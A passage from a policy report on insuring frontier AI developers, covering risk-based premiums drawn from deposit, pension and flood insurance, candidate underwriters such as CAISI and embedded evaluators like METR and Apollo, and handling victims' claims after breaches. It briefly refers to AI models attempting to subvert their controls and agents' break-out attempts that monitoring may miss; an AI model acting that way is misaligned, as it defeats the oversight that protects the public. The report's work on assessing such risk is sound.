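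The evidence on whether high premiums drive employers away is mixed. GAO found that an employer's size, union agreements and total plan cost mattered more than premiums, but the charge for underfunding has risen almost sixfold since that report. *Aligning the PBGC's Single-Employer Premium Structure With Its Objectives* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2024) concluded that premiums had contributed to a significant fall in the number of people covered. If so, the PBGC may have lost sound employers, since a company can usually leave only when its plan has enough money.

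PBGC's legal duties make such objections harder to resist. The agency must encourage companies to keep their pension plans and must charge the lowest premiums that will cover its obligations.

The FDIC deliberately undercharged its weakest banks because a premium that reflected their true risk could have pushed some into failure, and it would then have had to pay their depositors. In data from 1985 to 2000 analysed by Garnett and colleagues, 0.77 percent of banks in the safest class failed within five years of being classified, compared with 28.84 percent in the riskiest. If a failure cost the fund 10 percent of the bank's deposits, a break-even annual premium would have been about 1.5 cents per $100 of deposits for the safest class and 58 cents for the riskiest. The actual rates in 1993 were 23 and 31 cents.

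The safest banks were overcharged partly because the fund needed money and nearly all banks were in the safest class. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *A Brief History of Reserves and Premiums*, the 1991 law required the new premiums to raise as much as a flat rate of 23 cents would have. The few weak banks could not have paid that much.

### Differences that officials must defend

When an agency charges two firms different prices, it has to justify the difference to the one that pays more. The FDIC considered creating a tenth class, with a lower price, for exceptionally safe banks. It received 108 letters, most of them in favour, but the writers could not agree on what made a bank exceptionally safe. The FDIC dropped the idea, partly because a lower price for some banks would have meant higher prices for all the others. After many objections, it also ruled out using private agencies' ratings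 of banks' debts.

Procedural rules also favour uniform prices. Under the FDIC's 2006 rules, its board could raise or lower rates by up to 3 cents without consulting the public, but only by the same amount for every bank. Changing one class's rate relative to another's required a formal proposal, public comments and a published reply. Officials who were short of staff or expected a lawsuit would naturally prefer the uniform change.

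PBGC lacks some of the data it would need to set finer prices. GAO recommended that the agency study what more it would need to know about companies' finances and pension investments. GAO also suggested an appeals process for employers who disputed their assessment. Britain's equivalent, the Pension Protection Fund, already considered how a plan invested its money, so the obstacles can be overcome.

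### Programmes that returned to pricing risk

Deposit insurance is the best evidence that a flat price need not last. The FDIC published a set of reform options in 2000 and asked Congress the next year to let it charge every bank. It argued that safe banks were subsidising risky ones, and that older banks were subsidising new ones. Congress agreed in 2006. The table shows four of the nine original classes, with rates in cents per $100 of deposits:

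| Class of bank | Failed within five years | Rate, 1993–95 | Rate, 1997–2006 | Rate, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised, healthy | 0.77% | 23 | 0 | 5 to 7 |
| Well capitalised, some concern | 2.67% | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| Adequately capitalised, serious concern | 14.43% | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Undercapitalised, serious concern | 28.84% | 31 | 27 | 43 |

In 1993 the riskiest banks paid about a third more for deposit insurance than the safest. By 2007 they paid six to nine times as much, though still much less than their record of failures would justify. Since 2023 the rates for large banks have ranged from 2.5 to 42 cents, according to FDIC (2024).

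So few banks failed in the years before 2006 that the FDIC could not reliably predict failure among healthy ones. To set prices, it instead estimated the chance that examiners would downgrade a bank within a year, which happened often enough to study. An AI insurer could similarly set prices by predicting failed containment tests. But the FDIC knew from the 1980s that downgraded banks failed more often, and nobody knows yet how well a failed containment test predicts a catastrophe.

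Pool Re made a similar move with its yearly contracts in 2025. Flood Re is also moving in this direction, as it must prepare the market for risk-based prices before the scheme ends in 2039. Flood Re (2026) announced discounts for homes that obtain a flood resilience certificate or complete a self-assessment. Pool Re's experience with self-assessment suggests that the discounts will do little unless they are large and someone checks the answers.

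Switzerland has reduced building losses without relying much on risk-based premiums. In 19 of its 26 cantons, a public monopoly insures buildings against fire and natural hazards, and every owner must buy from it. A building's exposure to floods or hail usually makes little difference to its premium. But the insurers help to pay for fire brigades and protective measures. Because customers cannot leave, an insurer keeps the savings from prevented damage for as long as the building stands. This fits the evidence in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. A compulsory AI pool could pay for containment research and teams that test its members' safeguards, even if it never managed to price their risks well.

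### Which way an AI premium would go

Solidarity would be a poor reason for a flat AI premium, because the frontier developers are few, mostly rich, and choose the risks they take. A careful developer has no duty to subsidise a careless rival. Affordability is a better reason in the case of small newcomers, but a discount meant for them could spread to everyone, much as Flood Re's low prices reached homes with swimming pools.

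The lack of data would be the strongest pressure toward a flat price. Officials can easily measure revenue and computing power, but any estimate of a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe will be open to dispute. Congress might therefore base the charge on size and add one measure of risk, as it did for pensions. If that measure tracked risk poorly, developers would improve their scores without becoming much safer.

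Precise pricing is easier with so few firms. The FDIC had to sort thousands of banks into classes, but examiners could study five developers individually and set a premium for each.

Having only five developers also makes each premium increase a public dispute with a powerful company. The FDIC restricts disclosure of a bank's risk class, partly because the class depends on confidential ratings. With five developers, an increase would be hard to hide, and customers and investors would read it as a warning. That warning might be useful, but it would give the developer another reason to fight the increase.

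A developer could have enough money at stake to justify a long fight over its risk tier. In the earlier example of three tiers, moving from the middle tier to the worst raises a developer's premium by $322 million a year. Spending $50 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists would pay off if it improved the developer's chance of avoiding the increase by about 16 percentage points. If the developer won, it would cost each American taxpayer about $2 a year, and few would hear of it.

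If the law fixed the total that the five developers must pay, a developer's rivals would be better opponents of its request for a lower premium, because they would have to cover any reduction it won. They would have the money and technical knowledge to object, but also a reason to exaggerate its faults, so officials would have to check their claims. If the Treasury covered the shortfall instead, no company would have a reason to complain.

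### A formula in statute

If Congress wrote the premium into law, a developer could not pressure an agency to lower it, but could lobby Congress instead. The pension formula has raised much more money over time, yet Congress has frozen the part that depends on risk, and only Congress can replace underfunding with a better measure of risk. For AI, a formula based on today's computing power or test scores would be obsolete within a year or two.

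The 1991 deposit insurance law is a better model. It required the FDIC to consider the probability of a loss, its likely size and the fund's need for revenue, and let the agency set the rates. An AI law could do the same and add a minimum spread between the highest and lowest rates, unless the rate-setter published evidence that the developers were equally safe. The AI law should also forbid lowering premiums merely because the fund had reached a target.

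The French Senate has passed a bill, sent to the Assemblée nationale, that would automatically adjust the disaster surcharge every January. This would prevent another 24 years without a change, but every policyholder would still pay the same rate. The French auditors prefer a review at least every five years, with emergency reviews if the scheme's finances suddenly worsen. Five years is far too long for AI, but an emergency review after a serious incident would make sense.

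### An independent rate-setter

The record of deposit insurance supports having premiums set by an agency with its own examiners and its own income. The FDIC is funded by premiums, and it widened its range of rates once Congress allowed it to. The French government had the power to raise the surcharge but left it unchanged for 24 years, so discretion is not enough when the officials who hold it answer to voters.

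Even the FDIC undercharged its weakest banks, because it would have had to pay if a higher premium had made one fail. The official who sets AI reinsurance premiums should therefore not be responsible for keeping developers in business. If the government wanted to help a struggling developer, another official could do so openly, without changing the premium.

GAO suggested that Congress pair any new pricing powers for PBGC with closer oversight, public comment and appeals. According to Business Insurance's *Congress should consider changes to PBGC's premium structure*, GAO also proposed an advisory committee that would include employers, insurers and labour representatives. Such a committee makes sense when 25,000 plans pay premiums, but with five developers it would consist largely of the companies whose premiums it was discussing. An appeals process is worth copying, as long as the developer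 pays the higher premium during the appeal and gets a refund if it wins.

### Private insurers who share the layer

If the state sold a slice of each developer's layer to private insurers or investors, the law could also tie the state's premium to the price they charge. Suppose the buyers of a 5 percent slice charge 6 cents per dollar of cover for one developer and 12 cents for another. The state could charge a tenth of those rates on the remaining $38 billion, or $228 million and $456 million. The discount would reflect the state's lower cost of raising money. Developers could still lobby for a lower fraction, but it would apply to all of them, so it would not change which one pays the highest rate.

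France shows how tying a public price to a private one could go wrong. The French disaster surcharge is a percentage of a premium that private insurers set freely, but most of that premium pays for risks such as fire and theft. The owner of a hilltop farmhouse that costs €600 a year to insure pays €120 for disaster cover, while the owner of a riverside flat that costs €200 pays €40. For the link to work, private insurers must cover the same catastrophes as the state, in the same layer, and keep their share of the risk. British insurers can pass a home's flood risk to Flood Re at a fixed price, so they have little reason to work out what that risk costs.

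Private prices can also be wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises the views of critics of insurers as regulators, who point to cases in which insurers undercharged to win market share. The state would therefore need a price floor. It would also need a fallback for years when nobody would sell the private share, such as charging the previous year's highest rate until someone did.

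### Relief that does not depend on risk

When Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again, it also gave established banks a one-time credit of about $4.7 billion for what they had already paid into the fund. The credit reduced their new bills without changing the differences between the rates. This may be the most useful precedent for winning developers' consent.

With premium tiers of $48 million, $161 million and $483 million, a credit of $40 million a year for each developer would reduce the bills to $8 million, $121 million and $443 million. A developer that moved from the worst tier to the middle one would still save $322 million, whereas halving every premium would cut that saving to $161 million. The credit must not grow with the developer's size or computing power, because it would then reward the developer for expanding the activity that the public is insuring.

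## Who would have the expertise to underwrite frontier developers

Premium tiers, price floors and credits all depend on someone who can tell a dangerous developer from a careful one. In insurance that person is the underwriter, who decides whether to cover a risk and at what price. The underwriter of a frontier developer would have to:

- examine unreleased models and read the records of incidents inside the company
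- judge whether the safeguards work, including procedures as well as software
- estimate the size and probability of losses that have never happened
- refuse cover, or raise its price, and make the decision stick
- withstand pressure from the company, its investors and politicians who want it to succeed

Outsiders rarely see enough to underwrite frontier developers. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An underwriter relying on press reports would have known about only a few of them.

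Tests of a finished model would not have been enough either, since the attack arose earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, therefore argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, though Apollo was hoping to do that work itself.

### Government agencies

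The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office would be a natural choice to run an American backstop, because it helps to run the terrorism programme. Trout and colleagues want it to commission scenarios of AI catastrophes as part of that programme. Its staff understand how insurers report and share losses. But the office does not test AI models, and it cannot order developers to give it access to their systems. Insurers do most of the calculation in the yearly terrorism exercise, and they know little about frontier models.

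The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has more of the right skills. It tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers. Khan notes that the federal government also has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no company can match. She thinks the government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the people who know how to use them, but could acquire these. With only about five laboratories to examine, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

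CAISI would need enough staff to keep up with every new model and some distance from the companies. OpenAI's June proposal would have CAISI develop its methods together with the firms it measures. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Public consultation on each change would expose that influence but slow the agency.

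The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, also tests models by agreement with developers. It could advise a British scheme or give American officials a second opinion. Britain would probably have to make access to models a condition of cover, because most frontier developers are American and it has little other power over them.

### Insurers and specialist firms

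Private insurers can already refuse cover, and they lose money if they judge badly, but their technical knowledge is weak. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many underwriters are too trusting.

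Insurers could hire engineers, as American Nuclear Insurers did, if the business were large enough. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reports that insurers pay much more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. An insider he cites predicted that if a mandate covered catastrophes only under small, general policies, insurers would at best set up a working group and at worst give the task to someone who was already busy.

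The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) specialises in AI. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to lead a product team at Anthropic, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder, was METR's chief operating officer and sat on METR's board when the article appeared. These connections help the company understand frontier AI, but would be awkward if it had to set Anthropic's premium or rely on METR's findings about a customer.

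### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Non-profit evaluators have come closest to the access an underwriter needs. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check safety practices and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this.

Before then, evaluators mostly worked from documents. For one review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had a version with five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

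Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share architectural details when they matter enough.

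METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. A consulting firm has more staff to spare than a non-profit, but a public underwriter would have good reason to reject one that also sold services jointly with the developer.

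OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, with six people working for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
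- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests, in a six-week pilot that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

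OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

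In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee can usually speak to colleagues without permission.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would matter less to an underwriter than the restriction on whom assessors may speak to. An underwriter could raise a premium without publishing the reason, but it would still need access to employees, who are often the ones who know where the problems are.

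Employees also have to feel safe talking to examiners. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A backstop contract should protect employees who talk to the state's examiners and let them do so without their managers knowing.

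### Whether evaluators could do the underwriting

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that auditors of company accounts must meet a far stricter standard. He wrote before Anthropic published the terms of METR's access, which answer some of his concerns about publication. The terms give METR no power over Anthropic, which could still end the arrangement.

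A public backstop could give evaluators the authority they lack. If cover required developers to give evaluators access, a developer that expelled its evaluators would lose its cover, and the state would choose the evaluators and set their terms.

The shortage of staff is harder to fix. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with decades of established practice.

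Suppose each developer needed 30 examiners and each examiner cost $600,000 a year. Five developers would need 150 examiners, at a cost of $90 million a year. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a non-profit but would not pay for one year of this work. Premiums could cover the cost. In the earlier pricing example, a developer that let examiners rule out the worst estimate of its risk saved $239 million a year, far more than the $18 million cost of its 30 examiners. Recruiting examiners would be harder than paying them, because the developers want to hire the same people.

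An underwriter that held the secrets of five laboratories would also be a target for theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. One involved a stolen key to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The underwriter would need security at least as good as that of the companies it examines.

Evaluators don't set prices either, though some of their work would make pricing easier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that the company could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. An underwriter could use a result like that to set a price. In the earlier calculation, a developer whose monitoring missed 5 percent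 of its agents' break-out attempts had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a loss above $10 billion. If assessors found that it missed 15 percent, the chance would be 3 percent, and the price of the $10 billion to $50 billion layer would triple, from $161 million to $483 million.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors and its mutual

American nuclear operators set up separate bodies for inspection and underwriting. After the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979 turned the public against the whole industry, operators realised that an accident at any plant would hurt all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, studies best practice and recommends improvements. They also created Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures its members' own plants.

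As Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a nuclear operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections help determine NEIL's premiums. NEIL gets expert inspections without having to run them all, and a bad inspection costs the operator money.

INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, which worked because operators cared about their shared reputation and each would have to help pay for a large accident at another's plant. Most utilities also sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could revoke a licence if persuasion failed. INPO once passed damaging information to the commission, which led to the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

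Peer pressure among nuclear operators also protected the industry from embarrassment. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal bad practices at both companies. Other operators pressed for a settlement, and the two companies abruptly settled. An AI industry body might prefer to keep an incident quiet too, so a public backstop should require that body to send its inspection reports to the state.

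It is hard to say how much INPO and NEIL contributed to safety, since the Three Mile Island accident also brought much stricter regulation. Trout notes that American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operator's liability when the accident happened, and he takes this as a sign that mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because NEIL started work in an industry that the accident had just badly frightened.

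### A mutual owned by AI developers

Trout and colleagues think an AI mutual could share best practices and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. They still want it to work with traditional insurers and reinsurers, as NEIL does.

Shared information could also prevent honest mistakes. Suppose that each of five developers, judging alone, has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous kind of model is safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

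1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If the five companies pooled their evidence and made one joint decision no better than any single company's, the chance would be 10 percent.

The members would have a financial reason to watch one another, as under Friedman's shared liability. But AI developers, unlike the utilities of the 1980s, compete for the same customers, so they would also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults.

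NEIL also mainly insures its members' own property, which they would want to protect anyway. Much of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on third parties, and a mutual of AI developers would pay for only part of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information, could develop into something like INPO, but Trout thinks it has a long way to go.

### Engineers on loan

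Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done in their industry. Someone who has carried out a large training run knows which records to ask for and which explanations to doubt.

A borrowed engineer would have a conflict of interest, however. Suppose she owns $2 million of her employer's shares and finds a fault there that would cut the share price by 5 percent. An honest report would lose her $100,000 and perhaps her next promotion. If she inspects a rival instead, she might see trade secrets that would be hard to forget when she returned to her job, and a harsh report might raise the value of her own shares.

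Anthropic's requirements for evaluators rule out anyone who holds equity in the company under examination. That excludes most engineers from inspecting their own employers but does not protect rivals. METR keeps its embedded team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, and a mutual insurer could adopt the same rule. Engineers borrowed from developers could safely design tests, train permanent inspectors and explain how a type of system works, but they should not decide whether any company passes. A long break before they returned to related work would protect rivals' secrets, though it would make the posting less attractive.

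### Results of classified tests

Trout and colleagues want governments to share summary scores from their secret tests, and even crude scores could be useful to an underwriter. For example, an insurer might think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model would greatly help attackers. If the government's test rates 90 percent of such models "high" but only 10 percent of the others, a "high" rating would raise the insurer's estimate to 90 percent.

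The score would describe only what a model could do in the wrong hands. The premium should also depend on how well the developer prevents theft and misuse, which evaluators would have to judge separately.

Khan writes that the clearances, data-sharing arrangements and cooperation between agencies needed to use such intelligence don't yet exist in a usable form, and that creating them might be harder than gathering the intelligence. A developer could not easily contest a score based on evidence it wasn't allowed to see. And if its premium doubled the week after a classified test, attackers could guess the result and try harder to steal the model.

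Sending the score to a few cleared officials who set the state's price would therefore be safer than sending it to every insurer. The officials could combine it with other evidence and change premiums only on fixed dates, so that outsiders could not easily trace an increase to one test. If a score revealed an urgent danger, they could privately require stronger safeguards before the next premium date. The developer's cleared staff should be able to see the evidence and appeal.

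### One underwriter or several

None of the candidates meets every requirement:

| Candidate | Access to developers | Skill | Independence | Legal power over developers | People for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Insurance Office | None | Insurance | Answers to the Treasury | None | Insurance specialists |
| CAISI | By agreement | AI testing, with access to federal intelligence | Answers to the Commerce Department | None to block a release | Testers, but more needed to examine every model |
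| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | AI testing | Answers to British ministers | None | Testers, but no underwriters |
| Private insurers | What customers disclose | Contracts and claims | Own money at stake, but they want the business | Can refuse cover | Many underwriters, few AI specialists |
| AIUC | What customers disclose | AI agents and insurance | Ties to Anthropic and METR | Can refuse cover | A specialist firm |
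| METR | Deep at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | AI testing | No veto over it, but depends on companies for access | None | Six people inside Anthropic |
| Developers' mutual | Could be deep | Could borrow engineers | Its members own it | Can refuse cover | Would have to recruit or borrow them |

A single public underwriter would make good use of scarce experts. It could hold the classified scores, examine each laboratory and change the premium as soon as it found a problem. The FDIC combines similar tasks in banking, where it has examiners, sets premiums and pays depositors when a bank fails.

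But the FDIC also undercharged its weakest banks because it would have had to pay if they failed. An agency that tested and approved developers and also had to pay for their accidents would have similar reasons to overlook evidence of danger, and admitting that an earlier test had been too lenient would embarrass it. Lobbyists would also need to win over only one institution.

Dividing the work reduces these conflicts but doesn't necessarily provide a second opinion. Suppose testers miss a serious weakness 20 percent of the time. If a separate insurer bases its price only on their report, it will miss the weakness just as often. If a second team tests the developer independently and equally well, both teams will miss it only 4 percent of the time. With so few experts, the second team would probably share the first one's training and assumptions, so the real gain would be smaller.

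The state should probably separate testing from pricing and leave claims handling to private insurers. A permanent public testing body, built on CAISI but independent of any department that promotes the industry, could examine the laboratories and assign teams such as METR to repeat its most important tests. A separate public rate-setter would see all the results, including classified ones, and would have to explain in writing any premium lower than the findings implied. Private insurers could process claims without understanding how a model was trained, because they already assess damage to buildings, businesses and people. A developers' mutual could cover some of the losses below the state's layer, and its inspectors might find problems the public team had missed.

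A permanent team would take years to recruit, so the state might have to start with the evaluators already inside the companies. It would need to replace their agreements with longer ones, because Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would both end well before the first yearly premium came up for renewal.

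## Paying victims when a developer has broken the conditions

Even good examiners will sometimes discover a breach only after an accident. An ordinary insurer can often refuse the claim then. If a shopkeeper promises to keep his burglar alarm on and leaves it off, his insurer may decline to pay for stolen stock, and he bears the loss himself. But an AI backstop would mostly pay for harm to other people. If the state refused to pay because the developer had skipped a required test, the loss would fall on victims who never agreed to the conditions and had no way to check them.

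### What voiding the cover achieves

Suppose that a developer worth $12 billion causes $30 billion of harm, and investigators then find that it had broken a condition of its cover. Ignoring any retention, the state has three options:

| | Void the cover | Pay and absorb the cost | Pay and use full recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | $12 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Developer loses | $12 billion | $0 | $12 billion |
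| State bears | $0 | $30 billion | $18 billion |

The developer loses everything whether the state voids the cover or pays the victims and recovers what it can from the developer. Voiding therefore adds no deterrence and only moves $18 billion of loss from taxpayers to victims. It would add none in a smaller accident either, because the developer would pay for all of an $8 billion harm under both options.

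Voiding the cover would also save the state $18 billion, so officials would have a strong reason to search for a breach after a disaster, even one they had tolerated for years. In a long list of conditions they would usually find something, even if it was only a round of tests that finished three days late.

The threat of going unpaid after a breach might still give customers more reason to choose a careful developer. But victims who are not customers cannot choose which developer harms them, and few customers could predict a breach.

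### How motor, oil and nuclear law protect victims

Britain faced this problem with cars. Before 1930, the victim of a bankrupt driver could not sue the driver's insurer. According to a commentary on the legal database i-law, the insurance money went into the driver's general assets, and the victim had to claim against those.

*Part VI Third-Party Liabilities* of the Road Traffic Act 1988 stops insurers from using many policy conditions against victims. For example, if a policy requires the car to be in good condition and a driver with worn brakes hits a pedestrian, the insurer must still pay the pedestrian, and can then recover the money from the driver. The insurer must also pay if the driver lied to get the policy, unless a court declared before the accident that the insurer could cancel the policy for that reason. Since 2003, victims have in most cases been able to sue the insurer directly,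 according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Enforcing judgments against insurers*.

Under the Act, however, a passenger who knew the car was stolen cannot make its insurer pay for his injuries. An AI backstop could similarly refuse to pay a company that knowingly used a model after the state had withdrawn the model's cover, while still paying that company's customers.

The state's recourse should be limited to the developer and any customers who knew about the danger. In a case published by The National Archives, an insurer wrote to the mother of an injured man who had let an uninsured person drive. It said that it might have to pay his claim, but that he would then have to pay the money back. If the state could recover from anyone who had helped a model cause harm, a hospital that installed a faulty AI system in good faith might face the same result.

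Oil pollution law lets victims claim directly from a tanker owner's insurer as well as from the owner. The treaties described in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) make the owner liable without proof of fault, usually up to a cap that depends on the size of the ship, and require larger tankers to carry insurance up to that cap. The insurer can rely on the cap and on the owner's own legal defences, such as that an act of war caused the spill, but not on the owner's bankruptcy or a breach of the insurance contract. Fishermen harmed by a spill could still claim from the insurer if the owner had hidden a cracked hull from it.

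If the owner and insurer pay too little, an international fund pays more, up to a limit for each spill. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, which takes over the victims' rights against the owner and the insurer. By 2025 this fund and its related funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion, an average of a little over $6 million an incident. The record is therefore good evidence that the arrangement works for ordinary spills but weak evidence that it could handle a $30 billion loss.

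American nuclear law goes furthest in removing arguments about fault. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) allowed the government to make nuclear operators and their insurers give up certain defences in advance. Under the current rules, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, victims of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" do not have to prove that the operator was careless. If they sue within three years of discovering the injury and its cause, the operator cannot argue that they sued too late. The operator can still object that a claimant caused the accident on purpose or did nothing to limit the damage.

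The weakness in nuclear law's waiver of defences is that it applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that an accident qualifies under the rules in eCFR. In 1980 the Commission decided that Three Mile Island did not, so the accident's victims had to prove fault in the usual way. An AI law should probably waive the same defences once claims pass a set total, so that no agency has to decide first whether the event qualifies.

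### Fines for contractors that keep their cover

The Energy Department punishes its contractors' breaches without cancelling their indemnity. It can fine them up to $100,000 for each day of a violation, so one that lasted a year could cost $36.5 million. The department has since raised the maximum for inflation.

The law requires the department to consider how serious the violation was, the contractor's record, and whether the fine would put it out of business. In 2019, Congress added fines for retaliating against whistleblowers, and similar fines would be worth adopting to protect employees who speak to a developer's examiners. Another section bars courts from awarding punitive damages against anyone whose damages the government is paying. This makes sense because taxpayers would otherwise pay for the contractor's punishment, but it leaves fines as the only punishment.

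These fines can come years after the violations. In January 2026 the department issued its *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) for safety failures between 2019 and 2022. During such a delay, an AI developer would replace its models many times, and the managers responsible might leave.

Contractors voluntarily reported 222 of their own failures in 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2005 Annual Report*. Nobody knows how many they didn't report, but the number suggests that companies will report failures to a regulator that doesn't respond by cancelling their cover.

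### Collecting from the developer

Full recourse brings the state $12 billion only if it can collect all of the developer's assets. Suppose the developer also owes $10 billion to other creditors, and all creditors, including the state, share its assets in proportion to their claims. The state's $30 billion claim is three-quarters of the total, so it recovers $9 billion and bears $21 billion. If the state had voided the cover, the victims would have shared the assets with those creditors and received only $9 billion.

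Nuclear law lets the government secure its claim beforehand. If an operator cannot pay its share of the industry's bill after an accident, the commission can guarantee the payment. In return, it can demand the operator's advance consent to the automatic loss of its licence, and liens on the plant and its revenue, which give the commission the right to be paid from them before other creditors. A similar lien on the AI developer's assets would raise the state's recovery from $9 billion to $12 billion. The other creditors would lose that $3 billion, so lenders would charge more or monitor the developer more closely. Closer monitoring would help the state.

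It is hard to secure a debt against an AI developer's assets. Many developers rent their computers, so there may be few machines to seize. Their most valuable property may be the model that caused the disaster, and the state should not sell that to the highest bidder. The law should also leave the company enough money to pay the staff who are containing the damage, even if this delays repayment.

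Officials might also forgive the debt to save an important company. The claim should therefore arise automatically by law, and only Congress should be able to cancel it.

### Sanctions that work before insolvency

Recourse deters only a developer that takes the chance of a disaster seriously, and even then it may not be enough. Suppose breaking a condition saves the developer $500 million a year and raises its yearly chance of the $30 billion disaster from 1% to 3%. The breach adds 2% × $30 billion = $600 million a year to expected harm, which is more than the developer saves, so the public would want it to comply.

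A developer that complied and bore the first $2 billion of any loss would expect to lose 1% × $2 billion = $20 million a year. If it broke the condition and faced full recourse after a disaster, it would expect to lose 3% × $12 billion = $360 million a year. The breach would therefore add $340 million a year to its expected losses but save it $500 million. Offsetting the difference would take a further expected penalty of $160 million a year. If inspectors would catch the breach 80 percent of the time, the penalty must be at least $200 million.

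| Sanction | What it takes to reach $200 million | When it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Larger retention | An extra $6.7 billion in safe assets, at a cost of 3 percentage points a year | At once, if the developer must set the money aside |
| Premium surcharge | $200 million on the yearly premium | At the next payment |
| Fine | 2,000 daily fines of $100,000 | Possibly years later |
| Suspension of new releases | Two months' delay to a model that would earn $100 million a month | At once |
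| Claims on executives' pay | $40 million from each of five executives | When the state proves the breach |

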